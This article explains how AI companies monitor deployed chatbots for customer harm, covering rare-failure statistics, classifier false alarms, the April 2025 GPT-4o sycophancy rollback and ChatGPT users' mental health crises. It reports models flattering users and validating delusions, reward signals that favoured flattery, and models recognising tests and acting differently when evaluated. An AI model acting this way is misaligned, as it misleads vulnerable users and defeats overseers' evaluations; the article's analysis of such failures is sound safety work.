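# How companies monitor AI products for harm to customers after release

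## What monitoring after release is and why it is needed

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves and affects people once it is in real use. It applies to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and to the assistant on a bank's website. The companies that do this monitoring are developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which put models into products for their own customers. OpenAI is both, since it trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, whereas an airline that rents a model for its help desk is only a deployer. Developers and deployers look for incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and for the patterns of behaviour behind them.

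*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring after release. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in the spring of 2025 with more than 250 participants. In the report, the post-deployment period begins when a system goes into at least partial working operation, so a limited trial with real customers counts. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, excluding wider matters such as how fast businesses adopt AI.

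The NIST report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The examples below are invented and are all about one travel company's booking assistant.

| Category | Guiding question | What the travel company might find |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | After a model update, the assistant quotes last year's baggage fees |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | On a holiday weekend replies take forty seconds and customers give up |
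| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Customers mistake a guess about visa rules for official advice |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A stranger talks the assistant into revealing someone else's booking |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The assistant omits a notice that consumer law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Over a million chats, older customers abandon valid refund claims more often than younger ones |

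The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and companies are much better prepared for some than for others. Software engineers monitored running systems for crashes and slow responses well before chatbots existed, and a server failure usually leaves a trace in a log. But when a chatbot misleads a customer about a visa, the reply is fluent and prompt and looks like any other. Harm to customers falls mostly under human factors and large-scale impacts. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the category. Rao and colleagues also list obstacles related to visibility and incentives, which affect ordinary deployers most.

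### Why testing before release misses failures

Developers test their models before release, usually with an offline evaluation, which runs a fixed set of prompts without real users. People grade the answers, or the developer uses an AI judge, which is an AI model that assesses another model's conversations. These tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing two versions of a model on hard cases. They are poor at predicting how often something will go wrong, most obviously because their samples are too small.

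Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 conversation out of 100,000, and the developer tries it on 10,000 realistic conversations. The chance that every one of them goes well is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So about nine times in ten, the testers see no failure. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the released product, the same failure rate produces about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The number of harms depends on both the failure rate and how much people use the product, and release suddenly multiplies that use by many thousands.

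A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the likely failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which at 100 million conversations a day would still allow 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 conversations without a failure.

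Rates of this size are realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in a large sample of live ChatGPT traffic. Per 100,000 responses, their AI judges found about 322 with fabricated facts, 32 that fostered emotional reliance and 4 that broke the rules on self-harm. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million. By the same arithmetic as before, a sample of that size would miss it about 90% of the time.

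The rule of three is also optimistic because it assumes that a tester recognises any failure on sight. Williams and colleagues assumed only that they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times in their audit. With about 700,000 sampled responses, and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses. The rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 233,000 for the same sample.

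Researchers have found ways to estimate the rates of rarer harms without running billions of tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build deliberately unsafe versions of a model, in which harmful answers are common, and sample from those. They then use importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the real model and q its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates the real model's rate of harmful answers. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, similarly reduce the testing needed for a small open model by interpolating between it and a less safe variant. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt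 is to elicit the bad behaviour, fit a curve to the highest probabilities and extrapolate to the number of prompts expected after release. These methods help only with harms that somebody has already thought of. The forecasts also need test prompts that resemble what users will type, which Jones and colleagues suggest getting from earlier usage or a small beta test.

That is a serious limitation, because people use these products in ways nobody planned. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems. Any such list would also be incomplete. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, note that a system may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can foresee every use, such as two AI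 systems interacting with each other. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, applies the phrase "unknown unknowns" to failures that arise only under the full range of real use. Testing more prompts will not reveal these failures if the prompts do not reflect that use.

Some failures take time to develop. Many offline evaluations grade one answer to one prompt, but a troubled user may write for hours. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with a simulated user who pursued the same harmful aim over a long conversation, and scored the models' safety throughout. Models that answered safely at the start did not always stay safe. The study attributes the decline to the user's persistence and does not isolate the effect of length alone. Two mechanisms may contribute. Models attend unevenly to information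 in long texts, and they tend to accommodate a user's position, so one concession makes the next more likely. Because the simulated users were deliberately adversarial, the finding applies to lonely or confused customers only by analogy. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related problem with ordinary users, whose requests can look harmless alone but alarming beside what they wrote earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation.

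Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues gave a GPT-5.2 model transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classed 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. Often it could recognise a test by its format, such as an exam-style question. When the model wasn't asked, it remarked on being evaluated much less often. Such remarks appeared in its written reasoning in 27% of tests for scheming, about 1% of tests for gaming the grader and 0.018% of real conversations. However, a model may recognise a test without remarking on it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words.

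It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which the effect on answers was small at most. The direction of any effect is also uncertain. A model might behave well because it is being observed or, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, badly because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Experiments on covert action also provide little basis for predicting how a chatbot will treat a distressed customer. Given this uncertainty, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated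 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

The best solution so far to most of these problems is to build the test from real use. Williams and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The prompts are what people actually type, and the new model mostly cannot distinguish them from live traffic. The forecasts were useful but sometimes far off. For emotional reliance, the method predicted about 11 cases per 100,000 responses, but the figure after release was 32. Misbehaviour rates also changed considerably while a single model was in service. In many categories they changed more than they did between models, although changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain part of this. A company that wants such forecasts must already be recording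 and grading live conversations, and must keep doing so to learn whether the forecasts were right.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Once a product is live, it has more conversations than anyone could read, so developers first sort them with classifiers. A classifier is a program that labels a message or conversation, for example as a possible sign of self-harm. Two measures of its quality are recall, the share of real problems that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems. Prevalence measures how common the problem itself is, as a share of conversations, messages or users.

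OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share of conversations were real cases, one million conversations would include 100. A classifier with a recall of 90% would catch 90 of them and miss 10. The share of flagged conversations that are real cases would then depend on the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags by mistake.

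| False-positive rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

In the table, more than 99% of the alarms are false even when the classifier is right about 99% of harmless conversations, because harmful ones are so rare. At five minutes per conversation, reviewers would need about 840 hours to read everything it flags, compared with 16 hours at the lowest false-positive rate in the table. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

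The table's assumption that recall stays at 90% throughout is optimistic. In practice, a classifier produces a score and the company chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A stricter threshold removes false alarms but also misses more real cases. Companies commonly address this by working in stages, with a fast classifier checking everything and a slower, more capable model reviewing whatever the first one flags. OpenAI's LASER method, described on the company's alignment research blog, similarly combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. If the second stage keeps 90% of the real cases and discards 99% of the false alarms, the million conversations yield 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms. That calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but both may well flag a novelist's suicide scene as a real case.

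False alarms also distort estimates of how common a harm is. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier flags about 1.01% of conversations, a hundred times the true prevalence. An analyst can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but an error of just 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate can reduce the estimate to zero or double it. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its reported figures for rare mental health conversations.

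A classifier's recall is harder to check than its precision. A company can estimate precision by reading a sample of flagged conversations. To estimate recall, it has to find the cases the classifier missed, which in this example are 10 among some 990,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none. A company can therefore know quite well how many of its alarms are false but have little idea how many people the classifier misses.

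### The signals a company has

Classifiers can apply the same criteria to every conversation, which makes them good at detecting change. If the share of flagged conversations doubles in the week after an update, something has probably happened, even if the share itself is inaccurate. However, classifiers cannot detect harms that nobody has defined.

User ratings, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, are easy to collect in large numbers. Companies use them in A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions of a product. A rating records whether an answer pleased someone at that moment. This makes ratings nearly useless against sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or of the users' own interests, as the ChatGPT update of April 2025 showed. The sample is also skewed. One participant in the NIST workshops expected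 people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

Customers who complain describe what happened, so their complaints can reveal a harm that fits no existing category. But customers complain only if they know that something went wrong and think it is worth the trouble to write. Someone who believes the wrong refund deadline a chatbot gave them will not complain, and neither will someone whose delusion it confirmed.

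These counts are hard to interpret without usage figures. If complaints rose from twenty last month to forty this month, the complaint rate doubled if usage stayed level but fell by a third if usage tripled. Usage can also be a sign of possible harm, such as when some users start talking to a chatbot for hours every night. They may find it useful or may have become unhealthily dependent on it, and the company would have to look at the conversations to tell which.

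In human review, trained staff read flagged conversations and decide what to do. Reviewers can weigh context and notice irony, and a company has to check its classifiers against their verdicts. But human review is slow and expensive, it intrudes on private conversations, and reviewers disagree. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Some apparent classifier errors are therefore cases where the right answer is uncertain.

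Journalists, researchers, courts and regulators also report harms. They have no stake in the product looking safe, and they often document severe cases in detail. Their reports seldom show how common a harm is, because outsiders do not know how many similar conversations ended well. Participants in the NIST workshops also worried that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, which are private, so the most informative evidence often stays with the companies that built the models. In 2024, Stein and Dunlop compared AI unfavourably with medicines, whose effects on the population the US Food and Drug Administration tracks after approval. AI companies at that time reported incidents only through voluntary schemes.

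### From a flagged conversation to a changed product

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that she has lost her job. Over two hours she adds that she is not sleeping and that her family would manage without her. Then she asks which common medicines are dangerous in large amounts, and the chatbot answers as it would answer a nursing student.

A classifier that reads single messages does not flag the last question, but one that scores the whole conversation does. An AI judge then confirms that the case deserves attention, and it goes to a human reviewer, who has two jobs. The first is to decide within minutes whether to show the woman a crisis line and whether to escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority or to an outside body such as the police. The second job concerns the product and takes weeks, and a company can do either job well while neglecting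 the other.

As evidence about the product, the reviewer's verdict is so far a single anecdote. OpenAI describes five steps that start from about this point: define the type of harm, begin to measure it, check the definition with outside experts, change the model or the product, and keep measuring. For this conversation, the definition would be something like "risk that becomes clear only from earlier messages". Analysts would search past conversations for similar cases to learn how often this happens, and clinicians would describe a good answer.

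In May 2026 OpenAI announced a change aimed at this type of failure. It trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs and introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving danger to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and the tests imitate high-risk conversations, so readers cannot calculate from these percentages how many people the change helped.

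The company can then add the woman's conversation, with her name removed, to the offline evaluations for its next model. OpenAI already builds some of its tests from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests help prevent known failures from recurring, but they also fill the test set with problems found in earlier models.

The last step, measuring again in live use, is the easiest to get wrong. If the company revises its classifier while it changes the model, the figures from before and after are not comparable. OpenAI cautions that its own future measurements may not match its past ones for this kind of reason. The samples also need to be large enough to show a change in a rare failure. If a failure occurred once in 100,000 conversations and the fix halved that rate, reviewers would expect about ten cases in a random sample of one million conversations before the fix and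 five in a similar sample after it. Chance could easily produce that difference. With ten million conversations in each sample, they would expect about 100 cases before and 50 after, which would be clear evidence of improvement.

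## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had first tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it. The case is unusually well documented, though almost all the evidence about how OpenAI made and approved the update comes from its own staff. A week after the launch, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, likened it to a good report on a service outage. Later that year The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

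### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. For the next two days staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback.

Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the Times investigation, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other examples were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for "speaking your truth". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another user who, pretending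 to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations in praise of hunger and received them. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes Altman as saying "It glazes too much", where "glazes" is slang for "flatters".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. A company can do this quickly because it does not have to retrain or replace the model. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday and a full post-mortem on Friday 2 May.

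The response was fast, even though no automatic check was looking for the fault, but it relied heavily on users noticing the problem and saying so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. It also helped that people posted the flattery because it was crude enough to be funny.

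The posted examples do not show how common the behaviour was, and OpenAI's post-mortem gives no rate. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even one harmful conversation per thousand users would have meant 500,000 harmful conversations.

### How user ratings changed the model

OpenAI trains each ChatGPT update in stages. It starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, then teaches it to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it. Because the model learns to raise the combined score, the weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice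 of signals.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

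In an invented example of how this can happen, a user presents a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.6. The ratings signal, which predicts what users will like, scores them 0.6 and 0.9. A third signal, which rewards up-to-date information, scores both 0.5. The total reward for each reply is the weighted average of its three scores.

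| Weights | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% primary, 30% ratings | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 70% primary, 30% up-to-date information | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 40% primary, 30% ratings, 30% up-to-date information | 0.65 | 0.66 |

With either change alone, the frank reply still scores higher than the flattering one, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would approve both. With both changes, the flattering reply scores slightly higher, because the primary signal now has too little weight to offset the ratings. This slight advantage is enough to shift the model towards flattery, because reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many prompts. As the model shifts, it produces more flattering replies for the ratings signal to reward.

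Lambert (2025), who writes about training methods, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI probably trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, but a thumbs rating concerns a single answer. Lambert thinks this reward model was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to optimize the simplest one. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as is always the case with thumbs ratings.

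Other factors may have contributed. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff examined the update's components that Monday and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible and the accounts agree, but OpenAI's public accounts don't include the direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the ratings signal and compare the two versions.

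### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe, and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The version they released was known internally as HH.

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and HH's results "generally looked good". None of the tests that OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but their work was not part of the launch process. Employees told the Times that sycophancy tests were already under way.

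The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, such as people seeking dangerous instructions, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. They were not designed to detect the harm a sycophantic model can do to well-meaning users by agreeing with a mistaken belief or encouraging a rash decision. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and made-up facts, but used the results mainly to track progress.

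The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly exact description of the fault before it released the model.

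In the A/B test, a small share of users received the new versions. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This result seemed to confirm the training but was not independent of it, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then checked, among other things, whether it earned them. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident, because extra users reduce random error but not a bias that they all share. Anthropic later found that users also gave high ratings to some chats that risked distorting their judgement.

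The public complained about HH although the test group had not. One possible reason is that an A/B test adds up reactions to separate answers, and a single compliment is pleasant. People who used HH for a weekend, or saw dozens of screenshots from strangers, could notice that it praised everything. The loudest critics may also have been unlike the average user. Many users perhaps enjoyed the new personality, though that would not have made its advice any better.

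OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, despite the misgivings of a few expert testers, and later called this decision "the wrong call". Lambert finds the mistake understandable because, he estimates, a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, new models often feel odd to testers, and researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. OpenAI has not published how often its testers dislike an update that turns out to be harmless, so it is hard to say how much weight their misgivings deserved. OpenAI could at least have asked them for examples that analysts could count.

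The role of commercial pressure is disputed. By April 2025 the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, treated the share of users returning each day or week as an important measure. OpenAI told the Times that it watches whether people return because that shows the product is useful. Lambert, who had spoken to people training model behaviour at several laboratories, reports that they were not considering user retention at all, and regards the episode as an error rather than a deliberate attempt to hook users. The two accounts are compatible, because managers could choose between finished versions partly by how many people come back, even if nobody training the model aims for engagement.

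### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", which was probably true compared with HH. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding.

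GG's behaviour was not a complete surprise either. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to investigate. During the spring and summer, while the restored model was in use, some users had severe mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

A rollback does not fix a problem that the earlier version shares. HH was so much worse than GG that people noticed within hours, but OpenAI had left GG in service for about a month. A monitoring system that looks for sudden changes would flag HH but accept GG as normal. To discover that both were sycophantic, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on comparison with the previous version, such as the share of answers that praised a plainly bad idea.

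OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o that August. The card notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

### Criticism, and what OpenAI promised

Critics pointed out that the problem was already known. In 2021 a researcher had described the danger of models that pursue human approval above all else, and in 2022 Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's own Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company lacked tests it should have had, and so did not know that the model was violating its goals. Georgetown Law adds that several sets of test questions were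 publicly available. It also lists departures and cuts in OpenAI's safety work over the preceding year, but offers no direct evidence that they led to the decision to release the update.

OpenAI conceded most of the criticism. It said that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that its tests had not been broad or deep enough. It added that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It also said that no set of tests will catch everything, which is true but a weak defence because OpenAI had already written the rule that the model broke.

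Adler also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Much of the earlier research that Georgetown Law describes measured whether models endorsed false statements or repeated a user's political opinions. A model could do well on those questions and still praise every business plan. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

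OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, including personality, reliability and deception, as grounds to block a launch. It committed to doing this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback, and to let users choose between personalities. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them.

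### What later releases show

GPT-5, released in August 2025, provides the clearest evidence of change. During training, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal. On an offline sycophancy test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

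The April A/B test had lacked that live measurement. However, the figures were preliminary, and OpenAI gave only the relative decline, so readers cannot tell how many sycophantic answers remained. OpenAI also risks repeating the original mistake in a new form. If a similar automatic grader scores the answers in both training and testing, the model may learn to avoid the flattery that the grader detects and keep the subtler kinds. The system card does not explain how much the two graders differed.

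In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health conversations to its published safety results, but it still faced commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month Turley told employees the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By October, customers could also choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality.

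OpenAI has also become more open about small updates. Its March 2026 release notes, according to TechRound, described a change to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", the hints and cliffhangers that ChatGPT had been putting at the end of answers. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the default ChatGPT models released that August, gives separate scores for the previous model's May and June updates. It reports on emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy.

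The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol also arguably tested OpenAI's promise about blocking launches. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 9.9% of the new model's messages broke the rules on self-harm, compared with 3.3% of the previous model's. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant. But its live experiments showed no increase in bad answers about self-harm, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

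OpenAI had again given good results from live users more weight than a warning from another check. This time the live experiment counted harmful answers instead of measuring whether people were pleased, and the new model still scored better on the simulated conversations than the version from May. Whether the decision was sound depends largely on the size of the experiment, which OpenAI did not give. Suppose the previous model broke the self-harm rules in 4 of every 100,000 live responses, the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, and the new model tripled that rate. An experiment with 50,000 responses from each model would on average find two violations from the old model and six from the new, too few to tell a real change from chance.

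OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI introduced them because of Astra's hacking abilities, not its behavior toward customers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has ever stopped a ChatGPT update because testers disliked its personality, since the public doesn't learn of a cancelled launch unless the company announces it.

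Sycophancy remains common across the industry. In November 2026 Vladimir Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Anthropic has measured sycophancy in live use with a classifier that checks whether its Claude models push back, hold a position when challenged and praise ideas only as much as they deserve. According to figures Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for questions about relationships and 38% for questions about spirituality.

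## Mental health crises among ChatGPT users

The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored in April 2025 still tended to flatter users, and over the following months some of them lost touch with reality while talking to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told one young mother that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. OpenAI employees had worried about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020. But in early 2025 the company did not routinely search conversations for signs of distress, so it learned of the problem late and mostly from users.

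### Warnings before 2025

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI let other companies build products on its language model. One of them was Replika, whose app lets people create AI companions. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Replika's head of AI at the time, and use of the app boomed during the pandemic. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested OpenAI's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

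Some employees thought it too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for "adult content". That rule dealt with sex, but Krueger worried that fragile people were trusting a system nobody had trained to help them. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

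In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a journalist that it loved him. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a more humanlike voice, and outside testers told it "I'll miss you". This prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being.

OpenAI's investigators were still searching for misuse by users, such as fraud and child exploitation. A person who comes to believe that a chatbot is conscious breaks no rule, so a search for rule-breakers will miss the conversation.

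The company's leaders instead learned of the change from the strange emails that reached them in March 2025. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar". The emails were a badly skewed signal because they came from people so delighted with ChatGPT that they wanted to tell its makers, and suicidal users had no such reason to write.

According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and its classifiers automatically blocked answers that went against that training. But a filter can block these answers without anyone learning that the same person has returned to the subject every night for a month.

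### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In late 2024 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out a study of real ChatGPT use and a randomized trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the study and summarizes the trial.

For the study of real use, the researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers check a conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other twenty look for specific behaviour and run only if a related broad classifier has found something, which saves computation because most conversations contain little emotion. The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and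 the system kept only the labels.

Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of people who used the voice feature with heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Even among the heavy users, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The rate climbed steeply in the top tenth, and for a few people, more than half of all conversations showed the behaviour in question. Phang and colleagues point out that an average across all users would hide these people.

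A survey also received 4,076 responses. Heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of each group did. People who called it a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real. The survey reached only people who answered a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so it may have underrepresented users of the voice feature, which was at first available only on phones. The study of real use could not show whether the chatbot or events in their lives had drawn people in.

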